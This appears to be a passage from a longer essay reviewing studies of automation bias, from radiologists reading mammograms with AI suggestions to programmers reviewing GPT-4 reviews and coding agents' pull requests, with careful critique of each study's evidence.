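*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from bad suggestions. The study used BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists thought was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

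| Mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions better, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. A wrong category doesn't always mean a missed cancer, so these figures are not miss rates. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the study didn't compare the results with reading without AI. The gap between the columns therefore includes both the help from a correct suggestion and the harm from a wrong one.

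Experience may help more against false alarms than against a false all-clear, because an expert can check the spot the AI flagged and see that nothing is wrong, while a false all-clear gives her no spot to check. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of a set of scans as unremarkable on their own, but only 23% when the AI had wrongly flagged something. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times.

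The most recent replication, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), fits this pattern. It tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's national screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 normal cases the AI wrongly flagged, they did better with the AI, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%.

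That second result is odd if readers simply follow the AI. The scores shown with the AI's marks may explain it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers saw something suspicious when they worked alone. The AI put three marks on it, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and only two readers saw something suspicious when they used the AI. A low score may also work as a "probably safe" label.

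Eye-tracking showed that the readers also looked less when the AI had missed a cancer, making 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as attributing the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". But a 6% drop in fixations seems small when the detection rate almost halved. Some readers probably looked at the cancer but didn't report it, unless the lost fixations were the ones that would have landed on it.

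In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and were more accurate overall, so looking less doesn't always do harm. That study used mammograms from 150 women, half of them with cancer, whereas the British researchers had deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes in their set.

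### A screening programme with 106,000 women

The best evidence that triage can improve results comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist still read those with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

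Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced their reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The final results, published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson), cover interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of all cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

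Interval cancers are the closest thing in medicine to faults that turn up in production, so their rate is the result that matters most for triage. The trial aimed to show that AI didn't raise this rate by more than 20%, and it succeeded. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), which is consistent with a sizeable improvement but also with a rate 18% higher.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation, because radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may well benefit the women, and the European panel points out that most were small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes. But finding them isn't the same as preventing 1.4 misses that would soon have caused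 trouble.

Other recent work also favours AI. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in which an AI-supported workflow brought the cancer detection rate of general radiologists close to that of breast specialists. The study was published a week after the British eye-tracking study, in the same journal.

### How both can be true

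In their experiments, Taib and Bernstein selected cases that the AI got wrong and measured how well people read them. The MASAI trial counted every cancer, including the many that the AI helped to find. AI can make radiologists much worse at detecting a few cancers and still increase the number they find overall, as in the formula for the joint miss rate.

In the British study, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set, or 35%, and readers' detection rate for those 14 was about 32 percentage points lower when they used the AI. To find as many cancers overall as they did without it, they would have had to catch about 17 points more of the cancers the AI found. If the AI had missed only 10% of the cancers and readers had reacted in the same way, a gain of less than 4 points would have been enough.

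False assurance is also much rarer in a real programme. In MASAI's AI group, about 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer found at screening or afterwards. If the AI had rated a fifth of these cases as low risk (an invented figure), about 1 mammogram in 600 would have carried a false assurance, compared with 14 of 60 in the British test set. But if complacency grows when failures are rare, as Parasuraman and Manzey argue, radiologists in a real programme might miss an even larger share of the cancers that the AI rates as low risk.

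MASAI can't settle that, because it tested several changes at once. Images in the AI group came with marks and risk scores, and the number of radiologists who read each image also differed between the groups. Some radiologists may well have read low-risk images less carefully and missed cancers they would otherwise have caught, while benefits elsewhere still made the programme better overall.

One way to avoid this is to hide the AI's result from the readers. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's score. A case with a high enough score went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than ordinary double reading. Because the radiologists didn't see the score while reading, a low one couldn't lead them to dismiss a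 cancer. But two people still had to read every image, so the AI didn't reduce the workload at that stage.

### When AI rules out disease

Iris Chen and colleagues at UCLA studied the cancers that an AI had missed and concluded that radiologists "can likely trust low-risk AI results", as Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports. The missed cancers were few, tended to be smaller, and had no microscopic spread to the lymph nodes.

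Their conclusion applies to annual screening, in which a woman whose cancer is missed one year has another mammogram the next. It depends on knowing which cancers the AI misses and how many, and on having a second chance to find them before they do serious harm. A software team that wants to trust its "low risk" labels needs to know the same things about its checker. In the login example, the old sessions would stay open until somebody looked at that code again, and an attacker might find the problem before the team does.

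## Programmers who start from an automated code review

No published experiment seems to have repeated Bernstein's test with code, which would mean giving some programmers a faulty change with a false "low risk" label and others the same change without the label. The closest experiments instead gave reviewers an automated list of problems, a label about who wrote the code, or a genuine risk score.

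In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of 996 respondents had used AI to decide which changes to concentrate on. Of the 1,202 who answered questions about AI comments on pull requests, 89% checked whether the comments were valid. But a reviewer who checks only the comments can miss problems in lines that have none. One developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that colleagues would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it", which would lead to omission errors.

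### Twenty-nine developers and a review by GPT-4

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how starting from an automated review affects the reviewer. The researchers recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience and analysed 72 of their reviews. The programs were short, from 75 to 528 lines, and included everyday tools such as a stopwatch and a to-do list. The researchers had planted 48 faults in them, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and wrong logic.

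For a third of the reviews, the developers worked from scratch. For another third, they started from a review written by GPT-4 and could keep, change or delete its comments. For the rest, they started from a review that named every planted fault. The researchers wrote these reviews themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase them, but told the developers they were automated.

| | From scratch | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
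|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues the developer kept (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (average) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

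The developers kept an average of 89% of GPT-4's points. (The counts in the table give 81%, so the 89% is presumably an average of each review's percentage.) Their final reviews were longer but no better at catching the planted faults. They reported a median of 50% of the faults, the same as developers who had no help, even though GPT-4's review had already included 42% on average.

Most of the additional issues GPT-4 raised were minor. Two outside developers rated each issue's seriousness from 1 to 3, and the average was 2.2 for the planted faults and 1.6 for GPT-4's additional issues. One planted fault that GPT-4 missed made a program use base 8 instead of base 16 when converting numbers to hexadecimal.

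The experiment had only 24 reviews per group, so it can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. In the researchers' statistical model, starting from GPT-4's review left the odds of reporting a planted fault almost unchanged, but the 95% interval runs from about halving the odds to about doubling them.

### Did the developers search less?

The two groups with a supplied review took longer on average, though the differences were not statistically significant, and the developers still had to read and check the comments. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a similar result from Meta's own experiments. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw AI-written fixes, because they felt responsible for checking them. The slowdown went away when Meta collapsed the fixes on the reviewer's screen. A "low risk" label takes a second to read and contains no specific claim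 to check, so it could save far more time than a list of comments, but it could also cause more skimming.

Developers who started from GPT-4's review seem to have looked in fewer places. Their reviews covered 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for reviews written from scratch. On one Java program, three developers working from scratch raised eight issues in places that only one of them commented on, while three who started from GPT-4's review raised only three such issues. Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers mostly focused on the places the supplied review pointed to.

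Some of that narrowing occurs, though, because developers who receive the same comments and keep them will comment on the same lines, however widely they search. A developer may also have read a line carefully without commenting on it.

The complete review allows a rough check. It named four faults on average, of which an unaided developer would have found about two. So about 5.7 of the 7.7 issues in a review written from scratch were something else. Developers who started from the complete review added 5.6 issues of their own, which suggests that they kept looking for other problems about as hard as before. (This mixes a median with averages, so it is only approximate.)

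The results for the planted faults look worse. GPT-4's review caught 42% of them, and developers who started from it ended up with 50%. If they kept all of GPT-4's correct points, they found only 14% of the faults it had missed (8 of the remaining 58 percentage points). If they deleted one in nine of its correct points, they found 22%. Developers working from scratch found about half of all the planted faults. If they would also have found half of the ones GPT-4 missed, a person who searched just as well with GPT-4's review should have ended up with about 71%.

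However, the faults that GPT-4 missed may have been the ones that were hard to find. In the extreme case, unaided developers would have found the same 42% that GPT-4 found plus another 8%, and its review would not have affected how well developers searched. The overall percentages can't rule this out. Doing so would require a comparison like the one Alberdi's team made for unmarked cancers.

One review in the experiment was close to a false assurance: GPT-4 raised no issues with the Python stopwatch program, although it had four planted faults. But the 24 reviews were spread over 12 programs, so only about two people would have seen that one, far too few to measure its effect.

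If the developers really did find fewer of the faults that GPT-4 missed, a second reviewer may not help much, because two people who start from the same automated review are likely to miss the same faults. A team that wants independent opinions could have at least one person review the change without the automated review, or show it to everyone only after they have done their own, as Tufano and colleagues suggest.

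### A better tool

GPT-4 is now an old model, and current tools can find many faults that it missed. The experiment is still useful as evidence of how people behave, and *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites it on how automated reviews affect human reviewers. It is unclear whether people would behave the same way with a better tool, but if they did, it would matter less because the tool would miss fewer faults.

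Suppose a tool finds 80% of the faults and the reviewer finds only 14% of the rest. Together they find about 83%, far more than the 50% she would find alone. If she searched the rest as well as she does without the tool, they would find 90%, so her reduced scrutiny lowers the total by about 7 percentage points. A comparable loss of scrutiny would have cancelled out the whole benefit of GPT-4, which is a weaker tool.

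As before, the calculation assumes that she doesn't relax further as the tool improves, and that the faults it misses are no harder for her to find than the ones it catches. They could be easier, because a tool may miss faults that people are good at finding.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of agent instruction files, the documents that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Formatting made up 19% of the AI reviewers' comments and 3% of the human reviewers' comments. Missing content made up 5% of the AI comments and 25% of the human ones. The researchers then gave three AI reviewers the same changes that people had reviewed, along with the full repository. The AI reviewers reproduced between 1.3% and 3.9% of 1,912 concerns human reviewers had raised.

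Instruction files are an unusual case because they are mostly prose and have no tests to run, and the scoring was strict. For ordinary code, the overlap between what people and tools find may be much larger. But where they find different things, a reviewer who looks only where the tool points misses problems she could have found, even if the tool is very good at finding others.

### Comments and votes from other people

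Reviewers often see a colleague's comments before they start. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues (2020) in which 85 people, 57 of them practitioners, each reviewed one change, with or without existing comments. The comments helped people find specific types of bugs that they would otherwise have overlooked.

Spadini's result is encouraging for tools that point out problems, since a comment about one kind of fault can remind a reviewer to look for others like it. But the result doesn't show what happens when a tool reports no problems and so gives the reviewer nothing to look for.

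Triage can also steer reviewers' attention without a label. In another experiment that Tufano and colleagues describe, Fregnan and colleagues varied the order in which 106 people saw the files in a change. People were more likely to find a bug in the files they inspected first. Similarly, a program that sorts a queue of changes by risk could lead reviewers to pay less attention to the "safe" ones at the bottom, which is fine if the ranking is right.

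An earlier reviewer's approval resembles a "safe" label more than a comment does. Patanamon Thongtanunam and Ahmed Hassan studied such votes in open-source projects and linked them to how later reviewers voted. But their evidence comes from project records, not an experiment. A good change will tend to get repeated approvals even if no reviewer looks at the others' votes, so agreement between reviewers doesn't show how much they influenced each other.

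### Accepting a suggested fix

In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) studied how people decide whether to accept suggested revisions to code. On platforms such as GitHub, someone can answer a review comment with replacement code, which another person can accept or reject with a single click. The researchers gave 385 participants a code change to review that included one such suggestion. They varied how complex the code was, whether the suggestion was correct, and whether it was labeled as coming from a human or an AI.

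People accepted wrong suggestions significantly more often when the code was complex. The human and AI labels had no statistically supported effect, either overall or in combination with complexity. An experiment of this size could still miss a small effect, but the labels didn't dominate people's decisions.

Singh and colleagues had expected people to rely more on a ready-made suggestion when the code was hard to follow. If so, a "low risk" label might also have most influence on complex code, where a missed fault can do a lot of damage. But if people accept more wrong suggestions in complex code, a simpler explanation is that errors are harder to recognise there, and people may trust suggestions no more than they do in simple code. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity would be lower but their criterion the same.

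To find out whether a safety label makes this worse, an experiment would have to vary code complexity and the presence of the label separately. Singh's results don't answer the question because the labels indicated origin rather than safety.

### Labels about who wrote the code

A reviewer who sees the origin label "written by AI" still has to decide what it implies about risk, whereas the safety label "low risk" already includes that judgment. Programmers who distrust AI may read more carefully when they see "written by AI" and less carefully when they see "low risk".

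Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used eye-tracking to study how labels showing the origin of code affect reviewers. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all of the code before ChatGPT existed, but the researchers labelled some parts as the work of a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a piece of code with a label and others saw it without one.

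Participants spent more time looking at code with the label. They spent about 15 extra seconds, or 60% more, on a complex section of 25 lines, and about five extra seconds, or a third more, on a section of six lines. For very simple code there was almost no difference. But their eyes moved across the code in steps of about the same length with or without the label, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they read the labeled code no more thoroughly.

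Many participants nevertheless said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. Others spent a little longer on the labelled parts but said they treated all code the same. Like the pilots who remembered cues that weren't there, the participants did not report their own behaviour very reliably.

The extra time may not all be due to suspicion. The label also contained the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants said they used it. Some kept looking back and forth to check whether the code matched the prompt. The study also doesn't show whether the extra time helped. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers told participants that they wouldn't assess their performance, and they didn't measure how many faults people found.

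There is some evidence that labelling code as AI-generated can help people review it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in an earlier study by Tang and colleagues, people who knew that code came from an AI searched more, verified more and repaired the code better. The study involved 28 students, as *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes, and short pieces of code. The label did not verify the code, so any benefit had to come from what the students did after reading the label.

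Origin labels can also change people's choices after they have finished reading. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed people two fixes for a security flaw and asked which was better. The researchers then told them that a human had written one and an AI the other, although AI models had written both, and let them change their answers. The analysis covers 79 students and 14 professionals, who each made four choices.

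People switched from the fix they had chosen 17.2% of the time when it was attributed to the AI, compared with 6.5% when it was attributed to the human. The students accounted for the whole difference. The professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases either way. That is too few cases to show that the attribution doesn't affect professionals, but it is a reason not to assume that they react as students do.

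The effect of an origin label seems to depend on the task. It increased reading time in one experiment and changed some students' choices in another, but made no clear difference in Singh's larger experiment. When it does have an effect, it usually makes people warier of the AI's code. A "safe" label is meant to make them less wary, so these results can't replace a test of one.

### Labels that suggest someone has already checked

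Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci had people review patches from automatic repair tools in an academic setting. After participants had made a first choice, the researchers revealed which patches came from a security tool. Participants then switched to those patches significantly more often, whether or not the patches were correct. The plan for the experiment, *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (2022), called for giving some participants bogus information about which patches came from such a tool. The evidence was insufficient to tell whether people can distinguish bogus security claims from true ones.

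This is probably the closest of these experiments to a false "safe" label. It suggests that a reassuring description can persuade people to choose a wrong patch even after they have looked at the code. The information came too late to make them skip their first reading, so it probably changed how they weighed what they had seen. But the participants were choosing between patches, and that kind of choice is easier to sway than a decision to approve a faulty change. "From a security tool" also describes where a patch came from, not whether anyone has judged it safe.

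Iannone and colleagues gave all their participants a more direct assurance, telling them that both fixes compiled and passed the relevant tests. Students mentioned security in 49% of their explanations for their choices, and professionals in 27%. The professionals talked more about whether the code was easy to understand. The researchers suggest that the professionals may have taken security for granted because the fixes had already passed a check.

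If that's right, experienced programmers responded to an advisory check by focusing on something else, even though the task was to fix a security flaw. But everyone received the same assurance, so there was no comparison group without it. The professionals may care more about readable code, or they may have found both fixes secure and not thought it worth mentioning.

The survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* suggests the opposite. Reviewers rated how willing they were to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed automated tests. For every type of change, more people rated the AI-written version lower than rated it higher. The gap was largest for refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does, where 146 people rated the AI's version lower and 21 rated it higher. So passing the tests didn't remove people's suspicion of AI code. However, the question about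 AI always came second and asked specifically about an additional human explanation, which probably widened the gap. People may also be more cautious in a survey than when they have many changes waiting for review.

### Real risk scores

Two studies have tested risk ratings on code changes, and both found benefits. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness* (Yu, Cogo and colleagues, 2024), 48 people each reviewed three changes to a Java library. For 26 of them, a tool called Gherald rated how risky each change was compared with other recent changes, based on the change author's experience and the history of bugs in the same files and methods. The other 22 worked without the tool.

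People with the scores found 30% of the known faults on average, compared with 12% for people without them. Of the 26 people with the scores, 13 found at least one fault, compared with 5 of the 22 without. Those with the scores also ranked the changes more accurately by how faulty they were. So an advisory risk rating can improve human review, at least when it draws attention to the right places.

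The scores came from the project's real history, and the researchers didn't put a falsely reassuring score on a faulty change, so the average can't show what happens when the tool is wrong. Gherald also displayed details such as a method's number of past bugs. These may have helped reviewers see what to look for, which a plain "low risk" label doesn't do.

The researchers' data selection is a bigger problem for this question. Ninety people completed the experiment, but the analysis includes only 48. The researchers excluded, among others, people who reported no faults without opening the code, people who finished unusually quickly, and people who had probably reviewed only superficially. These exclusions make sense for a study of serious reviews. But a "low risk" score might cause people to skim, so the analysis may have removed the people who would have shown that effect.

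Meta has tested the opposite label on a much larger scale. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a randomised trial on 15,794 changes that Meta's risk model had placed in the riskiest 5%. Half went through the usual process. For the other half, Meta assigned an extra reviewer and warned programmers who tried to merge without approval from a suitable expert. Programmers could bypass the warning by giving a reason.

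Reviewers left 6% more comments on the changes with the extra steps, but spent only 1% more time on them. Authors abandoned 13% more of these changes, and the share whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by almost 10%. The same model flagged the changes and scored the final versions, so the last result doesn't prove that the changes had fewer faults. Authors might have removed what raised the risk score and left other problems.

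Reviewers probably treat "high risk" and "low risk" labels differently, so the 1% increase in reading time, which seems small for such a heavy intervention, doesn't necessarily mean that they hardly react to risk ratings. Responding to a warning takes time that busy reviewers may not have, while a "safe" label lets them spend less time on a change, as their workload already encourages. Meta tested what Meyer called compliance, the response to alarms, but the question about advisory "safe" labels concerns reliance, the response to all-clears.

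### Approving an agent's actions

The evidence on agents' actions has a similar gap. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) randomly assigned people to different ways of controlling an agent during a simulated day of 18 actions. One group first set four rules that determined which actions needed their approval, then approved an estimated 67% of the actions that reached them. The estimate was 40% in the group with a human in the loop throughout and 46% in a third group with an automatic arrangement.

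The approval rate may have been higher because people relaxed, thinking their rules had already dealt with the dangerous actions. But the rules also changed which actions each person saw. Someone who distrusts a certain kind of action can write a rule that blocks it, which leaves only more trusting people to answer requests of that kind. The paper therefore doesn't attribute the higher approval rate to the rules.

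A direct test would avoid this by keeping the items the same and varying only the label. Reviewers would see a mix of sound and faulty changes, or harmless and harmful actions, and a random half of the reviewers would also see the checker's verdicts. The faulty items labelled "safe" would need to be ones the checker really got wrong, not just any planted faults. The researchers would record whether each reviewer opened the faulty lines and whether she approved them, and the analysis would include reviewers who skimmed.

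## How people review agents' pull requests in practice

Until someone runs that test, the best evidence from everyday work comes from GitHub, the largest site for hosting open-source code, which keeps a public record of pull requests. Researchers can see when each review arrived, what the reviewer wrote and whether she approved, but not how long she spent reading. The studies in this section also don't track which changes carried a reassuring label or count the faults that reviewers missed. They can therefore show that reviewers put in less visible effort than before, but not that a label caused the drop or that the drop let more faults through.

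### Four hundred repeat reviewers

*Habituation at the Gate* examines whether people relax as they gain experience with agents' code. Yu and colleagues studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from agents, in projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. The data covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. For each person, the researchers compared the first tenth of reviews with the last tenth.

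| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The third row is what remains after the first two. Approvals rose less between the first half of each person's reviews and the second half, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest didn't change. The shift is statistically clear only for reviews of GitHub's agent, Copilot, where it was 9.1 percentage points. For the other three agents, the intervals include zero.

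Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was usually fine and reasonably trusted it more. They may have had too much to review, so changes waited longer and were then accepted. Or, after many uneventful reviews, they may have got into the habit of approving changes and inspected them less, much as Parasuraman and Manzey describe complacency developing. The researchers favour this last explanation and think a growing workload made the habit worse.

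### Did the reviewers relax or the agents improve?

Their best evidence is a comparison with human-written changes in the same repositories. Between January and July 2025, the approval rate for agents' changes rose from 30.7% to 41.7%. For human-written changes, it fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The July rate was lower still, but it is based on only 207 reviews. So reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone.

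But better agents would produce the same pattern, and all four agents received updates during 2025. The two rates would also diverge if people started giving agents the easy tasks and keeping the hard ones. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed about the same, but size doesn't reliably show how difficult a change is. The comparison also covers all reviewers month by month, because only 26 people had reviewed agents' code often enough in both periods to be compared with themselves.

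Yu and colleagues' second argument is that the reviewers who became more approving also cut back most on comments (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that if reviewers had only come to trust the agents more, they would have kept inspecting as closely. But people mostly comment when they want something changed, so a reviewer who approves more will write less even if she reads just as carefully. If approvals came with no inline comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4, the rise in approvals would lower the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, almost the whole observed drop. This is an extreme case, since real approvals presumably come with some comments, but the rise in approvals and the fall in comments still partly measure the same change.

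Yu and colleagues also report that approvals rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, which would count against general improvement in the agents as the explanation. They tested this by fitting a model to each reviewer's own history. But a reviewer's experience always grows as the date advances, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the model has very little data to separate the two effects. They also looked at people who had reviewed several agents, and found that their approval rates rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Devin and Codex, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. Progress by a single agent can't explain these similar increases, but progress by all of them could.

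The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. The wait runs from when the agent opens the pull request to when the reviewer submits a review, so it includes nights, meetings and other work as well as the time spent reading the change. The researchers suggest that people took longer to get to a change and then spent less time inspecting it, but they only measured the total.

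Habituation is a reasonable suspicion, but reviewers who responded correctly to better code would have left much the same record. A measure of code quality could help distinguish the two explanations. If reviewers were relaxing, the changes they approved later should have needed more fixes afterwards than the ones they approved earlier. Yu and colleagues have no such measure, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents really had improved. Their advice to rotate reviewers and audit long runs of approvals may be sensible either way.

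### Whether anyone reviews the change at all

These 400 people reviewed the changes, but many pull requests from agents have no recorded review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from the same dataset and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of those with a recorded review, 59% were reviewed only by AI agents. People visibly took part in reviewing 16% of all the pull requests.

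In repositories with both agents' and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing the two at similar rates, 30.1% for the agents' and 30.8% for the human-written ones. The overall rate for agents' pull requests is lower, at 16%, because it was only about 10% in the remaining repositories, which had no human-written pull requests for comparison. Duma and colleagues also count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even though someone may have read and approved it without commenting.

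The clearer difference is that about 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Counting comments therefore overstates how much people scrutinise agents' code. The results of Yu and colleagues are also harder to interpret, because some of the comments that became rarer may have been instructions. Reviewers will leave fewer instructions if they learn to tell the agent what they want in one go.

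In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that human review of agents' pull requests became more common, the opposite of what would be expected from habituation. In the histories of 2,860 repositories, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By February 2026 the share had dropped to about 12%, close to the 14% for human-written ones.

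The two studies are partly compatible. More changes can get a reviewer while each change gets less attention, and Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, when the other trend was only beginning. The later data also show signs of light review. Half of the agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of the human-written ones, and the agents' pull requests still merged about three times as fast in early 2026.

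Agarwal and colleagues also show how much depends on definitions. They sorted merged pull requests by which people had taken part in the review, and averaged the results across projects:

| People who took part | Agents' pull requests | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
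| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the person who started the agent counts as a reviewer, 65.5% of the agents' changes had an independent human review, compared with 48% of the human-written ones. If she counts as the author checking her own work, the figure for agents falls to 25.4%. Both views are reasonable. She didn't write the code, so she may notice things that its author would overlook. But she wants it merged, and if she misunderstood the task, she will probably misjudge the result too. A team that cares about independent review should record her check separately from a colleague's.

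In projects that let some changes through without review, people seem to have skipped review more often when an agent's change looked harmless, even without a program telling them to. They skipped it for 69% of the agents' changes to tests, 41% of refactorings and 25% of bug fixes, while the rates for human-written changes were between 8% and 14%. A study of "low risk" labels would have to separate the label's effect from this habit, since a checker will often give the label to changes that people would have skipped anyway.

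### More lines and fewer comments

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that auditors question AI developers' staff to find out whether those staff understand what they are building. To see whether review was already under strain, they measured activity in 2,135 GitHub repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026.

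People reviewed roughly 80% of merged changes that had no trace of AI. For changes with such traces, the monthly rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests. In June 2026, the rates weighted by pull requests were 78.8% for changes without AI traces and 71.2% for changes with them. Weighted by contributors, they were 78.2% and 78.1%. This suggests that the gap comes from repositories where a few people merge many AI-written changes. In a repository with a typical team, AI-written code was about as likely as other code to get a human reviewer.

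Reviewers did comment much less in relation to the amount of code. In early 2024 they left 4.0 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026 that was down to 46% of the early rate for changes without traces of AI, and 36% for changes with them. Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign of declining attention. Their counts also make it possible to work out how much of the drop comes from larger changes:

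| Merged changes that a person reviewed | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, traces of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines per change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Comments per change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments on each change, whether or not it had traces of AI. The rest of the drop in comments per line comes from the changes getting longer. That may still be a problem, because if the extra lines are ordinary code with the usual number of faults, a careful reviewer should have more to say about a 600-line change than a 370-line one. But the line counts include automatically generated files, which need few comments.

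The middle column is also an imperfect comparison group. Many AI tools leave no trace in the record, so the column will include some AI-written changes.

Review declined most for accounts that submit huge numbers of changes. Bodkin and colleagues found 42 accounts that had merged 300 or more pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged changes in early 2024, but only 20% in June 2026. Meanwhile, the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. Some of the decline comes from repositories that joined the data later, since the rate was still 44% in those active throughout. The researchers chose these accounts by volume alone, so it's unclear how many of them run AI agents.

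### Adding an automated reviewer

None of these trends isolates the effect of an automated check. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) comes closer by studying Copilot Reviewer, which GitHub introduced in February 2025. The tool comments on a pull request before or alongside human reviewers, who still make the decision. The study uses difference-in-differences, which here means comparing the change among 689 maintainers (the people who look after a project) who adopted the tool with the change over the same months among 1,902 who didn't. This method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the tool.

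After adopting Copilot, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. The comment count may include Copilot's own comments, which would account for some of the increase, so it doesn't necessarily show that people reviewed more carefully.

The assumption about trends may also be wrong, because maintainers chose when to adopt the tool. A maintainer who expects many more changes has a good reason to adopt it, and her workload would then have grown even without it. Similarly, a developer in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* described writing a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day.

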